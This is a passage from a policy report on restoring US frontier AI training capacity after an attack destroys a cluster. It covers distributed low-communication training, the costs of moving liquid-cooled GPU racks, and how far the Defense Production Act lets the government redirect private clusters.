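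The models also performed about as well as those trained the ordinary way. At 9 billion weights, the largest size compared, the model trained with the new method scored 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for the model trained the ordinary way.

A trillion-weight model needs much faster links than that. The required speed grows in proportion to the number of weights, so Google's simulated figures for a 5-billion-weight model can be multiplied by 200. With eight sites and 5-second steps, each site would need about 150 gigabits per second to keep its chips busy 99% of the time, or 38 if it sent 4 bits per weight instead of 16. Ordinary training would need over 7,000 gigabits per second even to keep them busy 90% of the time. In Google's tests, cutting the updates to 4 bits per weight made almost no difference to the model's error, but cutting them to 2 bits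 raised it by 32%.

Other groups have trained larger models, but there is less evidence about their quality. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model of over 100 billion weights on slow links 357 times as fast as ordinary methods could, with negligible loss of quality. The factor is so large mostly because ordinary training is so slow on such links. In 2026, the company Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B, a model with 100 billion weights, on 48 A100s in five American data centers. Training ran over the ordinary internet at about 65% of the speed of a single site, according to *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, an article in TAO Daily, which covers the cryptocurrency network on which the project runs.

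Orion-100B shows that a large model can run on scattered chips, but 48 A100s are far too few to train it properly. A model of that size would normally need about 2 trillion tokens of text, which would take the chips more than six years to process even at 40% utilization.

The previous record holder, Covenant-72B, had 72 billion weights and required each participant to have eight B200s. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out that when every participant holds a full copy of the model, the participant with the least memory limits the model's size. Orion-100B avoids this limit by dividing the model among the participants.

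### How much quality the methods lose

The evidence on quality is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a developer using DiLoCo would need 1.5 times as much computation to get the same model with eight groups of chips as with one. Google found almost no loss of quality with eight groups using its newer method. But Douillard and colleagues note that the version of DiLoCo in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) produced a worse model than ordinary training.

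Results from small models also depend on how often the groups exchange updates. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts text. With two groups, perplexity was 34.1 for ordinary training, 35.4 when the groups exchanged updates every 128 steps, and 36.4 when they did so every 512 steps. With four groups, the 128-step version was slightly better than ordinary training, so some of these differences are probably noise.

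Letting groups work at their own pace can do more harm. *GeoMesh* (2026) found that this severely reduced accuracy after training on the same amount of text. Google saw the same problem when it mixed two generations of TPU and let the central program use updates from one group at a time. The average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. When the program waited briefly for other groups to catch up, the score recovered to 37.0 and no chips sat idle. When it waited for every group, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time.

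In an emergency, this flexibility would let a developer start training on the first cluster it received and add others as their users left. Google tested this by training a model of 2 billion weights on four groups of chips and adding 12 more groups for half of the computation. Training took 62% as long as with four groups alone, the shortest time possible with the extra chips. Ordinary training with the same extra chips reduced the time only to 80%.

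Splitting chips into independent groups also reduces the time lost to breakdowns. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, Douillard and colleagues found that eight independent groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a single synchronized group, even though that group could continue with fewer chips after a failure.

### Using inference fleets for reinforcement learning

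Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because inference servers can produce the model's attempts at tasks while a smaller training cluster updates the weights. The inference sites exchange only text and weights with that cluster, and nothing with one another.

The text of a hundred thousand attempts, at 20,000 tokens each, comes to about 8 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit link carries in less than a second. The weights of a trillion-weight model take up 1 terabyte at one byte each and take 80 seconds to send to each site. If a site received new weights every ten minutes, these transfers would occupy its link 13% of the time. Less memory is needed too, since two servers with eight H100s each can hold the finished weights, while training needs 19 or more such servers.

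The inference sites can keep working while new weights are on the way. Developers often let them use a version two to five updates old, according to Epoch AI. *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a related method, in which models train on their own output. Splitting the chips into one group that generates text and another that learns from it roughly doubled the speed and slightly raised accuracy. The models had at most 8 billion weights, so the gain may be different at frontier size.

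The largest test across many sites up to the end of 2025 was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, which used reinforcement learning to further train a model of 32 billion weights. Over 800 groups of inference machines generated the model's attempts at tasks, using about four times as much computing power as the training machines. At that ratio, a developer that lost a cluster of 1 million H100e could replace it for reinforcement learning with a training cluster of 200,000 H100e and inference servers totaling 800,000 H100e. The ratio depends on the task and the method. The unreleased model would also be easier to steal because it would be on servers at many sites.

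### A test that would settle the question

The largest public pretraining runs over the internet up to December 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, at most about a thousandth of what the frontier model Grok 4 took. Epoch AI calculated that internet runs were growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. But these projects rely on volunteers and small companies. A government with several clusters of 100,000 GPUs would have much better chips and links, so the gap reflects how little has been tested and doesn't establish how large a run is possible.

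Short tests can also miss problems that build up slowly. When Reddy sent 4-bit updates between simulated sites, a very small model's error was 1.8% higher than normal after 40 exchanges but 86% higher after 640. The sites' copies of the model had drifted apart because each site applied a slightly different update. A simple correction removed the problem.

A convincing test would train a trillion-weight model on about 100,000 H100e split among five sites hundreds of kilometers apart, using at least two generations of chips and only existing fiber. A second run would train the same model on one uniform cluster of the same size. Each run would use 10^25 operations, take about three days at 40% utilization, and cost around $19 million at October's H100 rental price. If the scattered chips did well, a month-long version with 10^26 operations would cost about $190 million per run and come within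 a factor of five of Grok 4's training compute.

The test would mainly measure how much extra computation the scattered chips needed to reach the same quality. If mixing chips reduces efficiency by 11%, as in HARP, and low-communication training needs 1.5 times the computation, a government would have to redirect about 1.7 H100e for every one it had lost. Replacing a cluster of 1 million H100e would then take about 1.7 million, or 6 to 7% of the surviving American fleet, which the country could easily spare. If the scattered chips needed five times the computation, the developer would do better to train a smaller model on the largest intact cluster it could get.

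Google and Microsoft may already know roughly how much training slows down when it is split across sites. Google has trained Gemini across several buildings, and Microsoft is building a network to train models across distant regions. A government could learn a lot by asking them before it pays for its own test.

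## Whether moving the hardware is worth it

Moving 100,000 GPUs into a hall that is ready for them would take about six weeks and cost roughly $23 million in labor and transport, less than half a percent of the equipment's value. The computing time lost during the move would be worth far more than that. But a suitable hall is harder to find than trucks or technicians. Fitting one out for liquid-cooled racks usually takes seven months or more, and newly ordered racks could arrive by then.

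### Air-cooled servers and liquid-cooled racks

An air-cooled server with eight GPUs is heavy but simple to move. The DGX B300 weighs 168 kilograms, or 208 in its packaging, and draws 14.5 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA. Technicians shut it down, unplug it, slide it onto a lift and box it. They reverse these steps at the new site, where the server needs only power, network cables and air at 10 to 30°C.

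Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a single liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs. It has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, and nine switch trays that link the GPUs. HPE, which sells a version of it, lists the weight as 3,300 pounds (1,500 kilograms) with coolant and the rated power as 132 kilowatts. Dell's *PowerEdge XE9712* lists the weight of Dell's cabinet as 1,590 kilograms.

Both designs weigh about 21 kilograms and draw about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, not counting the rack that holds the air-cooled server. The liquid-cooled rack is harder to move because it is one large object full of coolant and copper links, and because few buildings can house it.

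### Taking a rack out and putting it back

Makers ship new racks whole, with pressurized nitrogen in the pipes instead of coolant. Lenovo, another seller of the GB300 rack, allows temperatures from −40 to 70°C for a rack shipped this way. If the rack still contains its water-glycol coolant, the minimum is 10°C, so in winter movers would have to drain it or heat the truck.

Draining compute trays takes a lot of work if technicians remove them one by one. In Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, they slide each tray onto a lift, cap its connectors and blow out the coolant with compressed air for about five minutes. Then they fill the tray with nitrogen, check the pressure and attach a tag that records the reading and the type of coolant. A pallet holds at most four boxed trays. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 25,000 compute trays, which would fill 6,250 pallets, and blowing out the coolant alone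 would take about 2,100 hours. Moving whole racks avoids most of this handling, if the doors, elevators and floors along the way can take them.

Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* allow technicians without the company's certification to do this work only if they have full access to the technical information and accept responsibility for the risks. They also need nitrogen cylinders, pumps, lifts and spill kits. An emergency crew could learn the steps quickly, but one badly fitted hose can soak equipment worth millions of dollars.

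Reconnecting the cables probably takes longer than dealing with the coolant. NVIDIA (2025) describes seven separate networks for an installation of GB200 racks, the previous model. Judging by the ports on each tray, 144 cables run from each rack to switches elsewhere in the hall. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would therefore have about 200,000 of these cables, plus those between the switches, and each has to go into the right port. The distances will differ at the new site, so it would be quicker to lay new cables there while the racks are still running at the old one.

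Once a rack is in place, technicians connect its power feeds and coolant hoses, fill it with coolant and check for leaks before switching it on. It then goes through the same tests any new user would run on a working cluster, but these are likely to find more faults. Lenovo tests new racks as complete units at the factory so that the buyer can deploy them directly, but a used rack has run for months or years since its factory test and has just spent a day on the road.

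### Moving 100,000 GPUs

The number of racks is:

100,000 GPUs ÷ 72 GPUs per rack ≈ 1,389 racks

At HPE's figure, the racks weigh about 2,100 tonnes in total. An American semi-trailer can carry about 20 tonnes, so ten crated racks fit comfortably within the limit, and the whole cluster needs 139 truckloads. If each 1,000-mile trip costs $10,000, several times the ordinary rate, to cover air suspension, a second driver and guards, transport costs $1.4 million. Crates at $2,000 per rack add $2.8 million.

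Labor costs more than the trucks. Suppose a rack takes 30 hours of work to disconnect, drain and crate, and 60 hours to install, recable, fill and test. The 1,389 racks then need 125,000 hours, which cost $19 million at $150 an hour. A team of 500 technicians working ten-hour days would finish in 25 days. Transport would add a few days and testing the whole cluster would add one to two weeks, for a total of about six weeks. With only 200 technicians, the labor alone would take nine weeks.

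These hours and rates are guesses, but even if every cost were twice as high, the total would be $46 million, which is small compared with the equipment's value of about $5.7 billion. I estimated that value from CoreWeave, which had $46.7 billion of property and equipment, mostly GPUs, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity as revenue more than doubles* (2026). CoreWeave's *Earnings Presentation* (2026) gives its active power as 1.5 gigawatts, so each megawatt represents about $31 million, and the 1,389 racks draw 183 megawatts. At Colossus 2's cost per H100e, the racks would be worth $8 billion, but that figure includes the buildings.

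An air-cooled cluster of the same size would need about as many trucks. Its 12,500 servers weigh 2,600 tonnes in their packaging and fill about 140 trailers if movers can stack them two high. The labor should cost less because there is no coolant to drain or refill.

The main loss is computing time while the GPUs are off. Turning off 100,000 GPUs for six weeks loses 101 million GPU-hours. The value of those hours depends on which price applies.

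| Price per GPU-hour | Source of the price | Value of six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| $1.72 | CoreWeave's average revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $170 million |
| $5.27 | Anthropic's original deal for the Colossus sites | $530 million |
| $10.85 | B300 rental price in late November 2026 | $1.1 billion |

The CoreWeave figure comes from dividing the company's revenue of $2.6 billion by its average active power during the quarter and assuming the power draw of a GB300. It is low partly because much of that power had only just come into use. After a strike, the higher prices would be a better guide.

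The loss of training compute is also large. The 100,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. In six weeks at 40% utilization, they could perform 3.6 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, about 70% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

Breakage could cost more than the trucks and technicians together. Little public data exists on how much equipment fails in large moves. Lenovo advises customers who want next-day repairs to keep spare trays equal to 2% of their order on site. If the move broke 2% of the trays, the cluster would lose 500 compute trays with 2,000 GPUs, worth over $100 million. Because each rack has 27 trays, 42% of the racks would arrive with at least one bad tray. Without hundreds of spares at the new site, much of the cluster would be incomplete.

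### How long real moves and installations have taken

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), part of Berkeley Lab in California, has moved its supercomputers twice. When it moved from Berkeley to Oakland in 2000, the machines were down for less than a week, but NERSC (2000) reports that the move followed more than a year of planning and months of construction. Its newest IBM system stayed behind and kept running during the move.

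Fifteen years later, NERSC moved back to Berkeley with a machine called Edison, which had 133,824 processor cores in about 30 cabinets. The move took a week, according to insideHPC's *Time-lapse Video* (2016). Users lost access to NERSC for only three hours, according to a Berkeley Lab profile of Jeff Broughton, a NERSC manager, though Edison may have been off for longer. Broughton said the center had bought the first part of a new supercomputer, Cori, and installed it in the new building so that it could switch Edison off.

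The 100,000-GPU cluster has 1,389 racks, about 46 times as many as Edison had cabinets. If one crew moved 30 racks a week, ten crews would need nearly five weeks to move them all. That is close to the 25 working days in the labor estimate, but Edison traveled only a few miles, and NERSC had months to prepare. A government that had just lost a cluster would also have no second machine like Cori for its developer to use during the move.

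Recent installations of new AI hardware are a better guide to how long the second half of a move, installing the chips at the new site, would take. CoreWeave, which cut its installation time from three months to weeks during 2025, added nearly 500 megawatts of active power in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, adding 183 megawatts would take less than five weeks.

CoreWeave's rate comes from many crews working at several sites, though, and some of the work must have begun before the quarter did. A single hall may not have room for that many people. Still, one site can also move fast, at least with part of its chips. Colossus 1 started training 19 days after its first rack arrived.

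Sellers report similar times for smaller systems. A customer story from Lenovo says the cloud company Corvex commissioned a liquid-cooled GPU cluster two weeks after Lenovo's servers arrived. NVIDIA (2023) claimed that its air-cooled H100 cluster "deploys in weeks". Lenovo and NVIDIA were advertising their products, but CoreWeave's growth makes the claims believable. Installation takes weeks if the hall is finished and there are enough trained people.

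### What the new building needs

The racks in the example draw 183 megawatts at their rated power and 215 at peak. HPE advises customers to wire each rack for 192 kilowatts, which comes to 267 megawatts of wiring capacity. Switches, storage and cooling need power as well.

The hall also has to remove nearly all of that power as heat. HPE's cooling units, which contain pumps and a heat exchanger, serve up to eight racks each, so the cluster needs 174 of them. They transfer the heat to the building's water, which chillers or cooling towers outside then have to cool.

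The amount of coolant a rack needs depends on the coolant's temperature. Lenovo specifies 59 liters per minute for a rack if the coolant arrives at 25°C, and 177 liters if it arrives at 45°C. For the whole cluster, that is 82,000 or 246,000 liters per minute. A hall's pumps and pipes may therefore be large enough for coolant at 25°C but far too small for coolant at 45°C.

Liquid cooling removes only about 90% of a rack's heat. The remaining 13.5 kilowatts or so goes into the air, which is almost as much as an air-cooled server with eight GPUs gives off. The hall therefore also needs an air-cooling system that can handle about 19 megawatts.

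A building can also be unsuitable because its floors are too weak. A rack of HPE's dimensions puts about 2,300 kilograms on each square meter it covers, while office floors are typically built for around 250. Aisles between the racks spread the load, but an ordinary office building would still be unsuitable, and so would many older data centers with raised floors.

NVIDIA recommends that buildings for its GB200 clusters meet the Tier 3 standard, under which staff can maintain any part of the power and cooling without shutting the site down. In an emergency, a government could drop this requirement and accept more interruptions, but it couldn't drop the requirements for water or the floor.

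Air-cooled servers are much less demanding. A DGX B300 draws just under 15 kilowatts, the most that the better racks for ordinary processors can supply, so an existing data center could take one per rack. But the 12,500 servers would need as many of these racks, and spreading them out makes the network larger and its cables longer.

### Whether the building sets the pace

CoreWeave's experience in late 2025 suggests that finished buildings can be scarcer than chips. On the company's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Michael Intrator said that a data center developer was behind schedule. He said there was plenty of power and that the difficulty was "the powered shell", a building with electricity connected and ready for equipment.

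The company's accounts support this. Infrastructure it had paid for but not yet put into service grew by $2.8 billion in three months, to $6.9 billion. The finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, attributed the growth to the late buildings. If half of the $6.9 billion was for GPU racks at about $4 million each, more than 800 racks, with about 60,000 GPUs, had no building ready for them.

CoreWeave had a reason to blame its suppliers, since it lowered its revenue forecast on the same call. It also expected to make up most of the delay within the next quarter. So this was a delay of a few months at one developer's sites, although Intrator called the problem "systemic" and expected other companies to report it too.

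Retrofitting an existing hall takes longer than that. According to the Lenovo customer story, a data center upgrade with advanced cooling typically takes from 7 to more than 12 months. Corvex avoided the upgrade by using equipment that passes heat from the liquid to the room's air, which works only if the room's cooling system can remove that much heat. Even xAI, which was exceptionally fast, needed 122 days to build Colossus 1. The six weeks for a physical move are short compared with any of these times.

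Local opposition could add to them. Fortune reports that 18 states have restricted data centers or are considering significant restrictions. Such objections might be overridden in a national emergency, but transformers and cooling towers would still take as long to obtain.

The building therefore determines how long the move takes, unless it is already finished. In a finished hall, the timing depends mostly on the number of trained technicians and how long testing takes. Transport takes only a few days in either case.

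This also weakens the case for filling an empty hall with used racks. New racks that are waiting for a building could go there instead. Installing them displaces no users and, by the estimates above, takes 60 hours of work per rack, compared with 90 to move a used one. If technicians are scarce, a crew could install three new racks in the time it takes to move two used ones.

### When a move pays off

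A move gains training capacity only if the chips are much more useful at the new site, and only after they have made up for the time they were off. The break-even time can be worked out from three numbers:

break-even time = time to prepare the hall + time off ÷ (1 − usefulness in place)

Usefulness in place is the training progress the chips would make where they are, as a share of what they would make in a single cluster. If low-communication training needs 1.5 times the computation, usefulness in place is two-thirds. The formula assumes that the chips keep working at the old site until the hall is ready.

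| Usefulness in place | Break-even if the hall is ready | Break-even if the hall needs 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 18 weeks | 48 weeks |
| One-fifth | 7.5 weeks | 37.5 weeks |
| None | 6 weeks | 36 weeks |

If the chips are in a few large clusters that can share a run, moving them leaves the developer worse off until four months after the move begins, when it starts to gain. If the hall receiving them is unfinished, breaking even takes most of a year. New GB300 racks ordered on the day of the strike should arrive within 14 to 26 weeks, before the hall is finished, so the old racks could keep working where they are.

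Moving the hardware makes more sense for small company server rooms. A room with 1,000 GPUs is almost useless for frontier pretraining by itself, and few companies will have a connection fast enough to share a training run with other sites. The servers are also likely to be air-cooled. If each weighs as much as a DGX B300, the room's 125 servers and their packaging weigh 26 tonnes, or two truckloads. If each server takes four person-hours to remove, ten people can clear the room in five days.

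A hundred crews could empty a hundred such rooms in a week and collect 100,000 GPUs. But the new site would need a scale-out network to connect them all, and the servers may have different network cards and GPU generations. The companies might also have to move their existing work to a cloud, which would offset some of the gain. Many of these servers could be useful for research experiments or reinforcement learning without being moved.

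A half-empty hall that already houses part of a cluster is another good destination. Suppose it holds 60,000 GPUs and has power, cooling and network ports for 40,000 more. The developer can train on the 60,000 while crews bring in the rest, so only the chips being moved sit idle. The owner has probably ordered new racks for the empty space, but if a blockade has stopped deliveries, used racks are the only way to fill it. Moving hardware therefore makes the most sense when new chips can't be delivered, which is also when existing chips matter most.

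If officials consider a site unsafe, moving its hardware can be worthwhile even if it adds no training capacity, because the move protects the chips. Moving the 100,000 GPUs costs about $550 million, including lost computing time valued at the Colossus price, and the racks are worth about $5.7 billion. The move is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the chance of losing them by at least 10 percentage points, or by less if replacements would take a long time to arrive. That reduction is far from certain if the move gathers the chips of many sites in one building.

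## What United States law lets the government take

After a strike, the President could quickly put a developer first in line for cloud computing time and newly made chips. The legal case for giving the developer sole use of another company's cluster is weaker but respectable, and the case for removing installed chips from a private building is poor. All three actions would depend mainly on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. As of early December 2026, the Act is due to expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it again.

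### A law on short extensions

Most of the Act's powers lapsed from October through November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress revived them until January 30, 2026, and then extended them until September 30. The latest extension, in a stopgap spending law, moves the expiry date to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The stopgap became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

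If the Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new contracts with a priority rating or add ratings to existing ones. But Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* argues that they could still place rated orders under framework contracts that already had a rating. An agency worried about a lapse could sign rated framework contracts with cloud companies now, commit to a small minimum purchase, and order the rest of the computing time if it needed it.

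The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that short extensions give Congress more time to consider changes to the Act. They also create more expiration dates, and so more times when a strike could come after the Act, the government's main legal tool, has lapsed. Congress might restore it quickly. In 2001 it passed $40 billion in emergency spending three days after the September 11 attacks.

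### Priority, acceptance and allocation

The compulsory powers are in Title I of the Act, at 50 U.S.C. 4511. With a priority order, the President can require a company to perform a contract for national defense before its other contracts. To secure that priority, he can also make a capable company accept a contract it does not want. The power of allocation lets him divide materials, services and facilities among users on whatever terms he thinks national defense requires.

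In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that agencies routinely use priority orders for defense purchases, including software and IT services. He considers compelled contracts and allocation largely untested.

The Act's definitions are broad enough to cover a training cluster. "Materials" include manufactured products and their components, and "facilities" include buildings and the services that go with them. Priority orders do not apply to employment contracts, however, so the government could order a cloud company to run a cluster for a new customer but could not order a particular network engineer to stay in the job.

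The training also has to serve national defense, which is defined to include military production, homeland security, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Replacing a cluster that a foreign power has destroyed could count as restoration, especially if the armed forces use the developer's models. The case is weaker for a company that mostly sells a chatbot. Under a 2012 executive order, the Defense, Energy or Homeland Security Department has to determine in writing that a program promotes national defense, and courts rarely question such judgments.

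The Act lets a President order companies to supply private customers as well as the government. In January 2001, Presidents Clinton and Bush used it to make gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility that was running out of money. A President could similarly order a cloud company to serve a private AI developer.

Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that the defense need cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market.

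Taking over one cluster of 1 million H100e would affect about 4% of the surviving American fleet, so the government could argue that this is not control of general distribution. It could hardly say the same of the strike simulation's transfer, which gives one company nine-tenths of the nation's AI chips. The government should have little trouble making the findings after an attack, because GPU prices were already high for most of 2026 and losing a leading cluster would make chips scarcer.

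### How long an owner has to answer

The Commerce Department's rules for these powers are in part 700 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Orders under these rules are rated either DO or DX. DO orders come before all unrated work, and DX orders, which are for programs of the highest national priority, come before both.

A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. An emergency preparedness order responding to a disaster that has already happened can set a deadline as short as six hours. Emergency preparedness includes restoring vital facilities after a man-made disaster, so an order to replace a destroyed cluster might qualify. If the government could not show that the cluster was vital, the owner would have two or three weeks to respond, about as long as the technical transfer takes.

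Owners have to accept rated orders unless the rules give them a reason not to, and they cannot charge more than they charge other customers for comparable orders. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a company may refuse:

- a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment
- an order for something it does not supply
- an order for something it makes or keeps only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years

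If the company cannot deliver by the requested date, it has to reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. This could cause real delay, because an owner could say it needs three weeks to clear out its current users, and only someone who knew the site well could tell whether two would be enough.

The rules also require the owner to reschedule unrated customers only as far as necessary to meet the rated order. A cloud company with 30,000 free GPUs and a rated order for 100,000 would use the free ones first and then displace customers for the other 70,000. It could choose which customers to displace unless Commerce instructed otherwise.

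Willful violations carry fines of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is negligible for a company that owns a frontier cluster, but its executives would probably take the prospect of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

Under the Act, a displaced customer cannot win damages from the owner for a breach of contract that results from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection does not expire with the rest of the Act. The notice period in SpaceX's lease to Anthropic therefore need not delay a valid order for Colossus 1, because SpaceX would not owe Anthropic damages for breaking the lease.

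### Three kinds of demand

The table rates how well each power fits what a government might demand. These ratings are judgments, since no court has ruled on an order for an AI cluster.

| Demand | Priority order | Allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time on a commercial cloud | Strong | Usually unnecessary |
| Sole use of a cluster the owner rents out | Fairly strong | Arguable |
| Sole use of a cluster the owner keeps for itself | Weak | Arguable |
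| Removal of installed chips | Very weak | Weak |

Computing time is the easiest demand to defend because cloud companies already sell it, and the government would be asking only to get it sooner, at an ordinary price. The main legal limit is that other rated orders may already cover the capacity. If a defense contractor had reserved 20,000 GPUs under a DO order, a later DO order could not take priority over it, but a DX order could.

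An order for a whole cluster can be almost as ordinary if the owner has already rented out whole clusters. SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1 to one customer, so it could not easily claim that it does not supply this service. The current tenant, which expected exclusive use of the site until 2029, could object that it has already bought all the computing time the owner had to sell. But a sensible reading is that an owner performs a lease day by day, and the Act lets one contract take priority over the performance of another.

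A company that has built a cluster for its own models and never rented it out is a harder case, because it could use the own-use exception to refuse a priority order. Commerce could override the refusal or issue an allocation order instead. Its rules provide for a directive that makes a company divert a facility from one use to another, which almost exactly describes redirecting a cluster in place. The rules reserve allocation for cases where priority orders would not meet the defense need or would severely disrupt the wider economy, so the government would have to explain why it could not use rented clusters.

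An allocation order is also harder to avoid once received. The owner must comply and report any part it cannot carry out. It can request an exception for hardship, but must still comply unless Commerce grants relief in writing.

The government would have difficulty using a purchase order to remove installed chips, because companies that own them do not normally sell used servers and could refuse an order for something they do not supply. A directive to divert the chips to another use would not clearly allow the government to remove and keep them. The government would lose little by giving up on removal, since moving hardware rarely restores training faster than using it where it is.

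A priority order fits newly made chips very well, because Nvidia and the companies that build its servers sell them every day, and the Act is best at changing which customers are served first. A new B300 order takes 26 to 40 weeks because other customers are ahead of it, and a rated order could put a developer ahead of buyers who had waited most of a year. The chips would still have to be made, and the developer would still need a building for them.

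### The requisition power that Congress let expire

Title II of the 1950 Act allowed the President to requisition equipment and other property for national defense if the need was immediate and he had exhausted other ways of getting it on fair terms. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let Title II expire in 1953, along with the powers over wages, prices, labor disputes and credit, and renewed only Titles I, III and VII.

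A court could conclude from this history that Congress evidently thought of requisition and allocation as different powers, because it put them in different titles. It could also conclude that Congress, having dropped requisition and kept allocation, probably did not mean allocation to serve the same purpose. The government could reply that Title I has not become any narrower since 1950, so the allocation power still covers everything it covered then. Both arguments are sound, and they can be reconciled. The government can decide who uses the chips in a building, at least for a while, but it cannot take ownership of them.

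### How far allocation reaches

The best argument for a broad reading is the text. Congress gave the President power to allocate facilities to whatever extent he thinks necessary, with few exceptions. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration copper, aluminum and other materials between military and civilian factories. It told thousands of private companies how much metal they could use, which was more intrusive in total than redirecting one cluster would be.

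More recent uses have been smaller. Rozenshtein notes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used these powers to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. For example, on April 3, 2020, President Trump issued an instruction to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a rule in effect by April 7. Officials can therefore draft an allocation order in days. The example is less useful as a legal precedent, because holding a shipment of gloves at the border interferes with a business much less than stopping its research and letting a competitor move in.

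James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose work Rozenshtein cites, emphasizes that the government has made little use of allocation since the Korean War. He describes the wording as something government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Disuse does not repeal the law, but the government would have few past uses to cite in court.

Presidents have used other parts of the Act more freely. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes administrations of both parties for subsidizing favored industries by defining national defense ever more broadly. In October 2026, for example, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Companies rarely sue over a subsidy they have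 accepted, so these uses are weak evidence of how courts would treat compulsion.

Owners could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive exercises powers of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently relied on it to strike down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Demands under the Defense Production Act are easier to defend than the tariffs because the Act exists to let the President direct industry. But he thinks they become harder to defend the further they go beyond priority access to existing products.

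The size of the demand should also matter. Suppose a leader with a quarter of the nation's AI compute loses 1 million H100e. To give it nine-tenths of what remains, as in the simulation, the government would have to take another 16 to 20 million H100e. At October's H100 rental price, six months' use of those chips would be worth about $190 billion to $240 billion, and a court could easily treat this as a major question. If the government redirected only 1 million H100e, six months' use would be worth about $12 billion, which is not far outside the range of a large defense program.

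The best-known limit on presidential seizure is the Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On April 8 of that year, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Black wrote for the majority that the power to seize the mills had to come from a law or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to Truman.

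The requisition title was still in force at the time, but Truman had not used it because his lawyers considered the process "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947, Congress had considered giving the President a general power to seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. Justice Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on heavily, that the President's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, weaker when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will.

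The steel case is hardly an obstacle to a priority order, because Congress has clearly authorized such orders. It is a serious obstacle to removing chips, because Congress created a power to requisition equipment and then let it lapse, which brings the President close to the category where Jackson considered presidential power weakest. Taking sole use of a private cluster falls in between. The government could cite a statute, as Truman could not, but the parties would dispute whether "allocate" covers sole use. A directive that left the owner's staff running the machines and returned the site after six months would be much easier to defend than one that shut the owner out.

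### The threat against Anthropic

The government nearly tested these questions on an AI company in February 2026. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic did not want the military to use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

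Rozenshtein's analysis depends on what the government was demanding. If it wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. If the government wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, it would be asking for something new. Baker argues that Congress would have said so clearly in the Act if it had meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security hold that companies can be required to supply such things.

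By the same test, a demand for computing time is much easier to defend than either demand on Anthropic. The cloud company would supply the same GPUs, network and technicians to a different customer. An order to rewire an inference fleet into a training cluster would be closer to the retraining demand, since the owner would have to build something it does not offer. This is another reason for a government to look for clusters that already train models.

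Forced retraining also raises a free speech question, because a company might argue that its training choices express its values. A cluster owner could object to supporting a rival's model, but its argument would be weaker because lending machines to a customer is not usually a form of expression.

Disputes over contract terms could still cause trouble. Some cloud contracts restrict how customers may use the machines, and an owner might insist on those restrictions as part of its regular terms. It might also want years of guaranteed payments, as it does from its other large customers, even though the developer needs the site for only six months. Commerce can override such refusals, but companies will sometimes resist even when the customer is the Pentagon and they have three days to decide, as in the Anthropic dispute.

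The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the litigation moved to that decision. A federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, while an appeals court upheld another in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. The rulings concern other laws, so they do not settle what the Defense Production Act allows, but they suggest that an owner could ask a court to examine the government's motives. An order would be easier to challenge if officials had passed over a more suitable cluster and chosen one owned by a company they had been feuding with.

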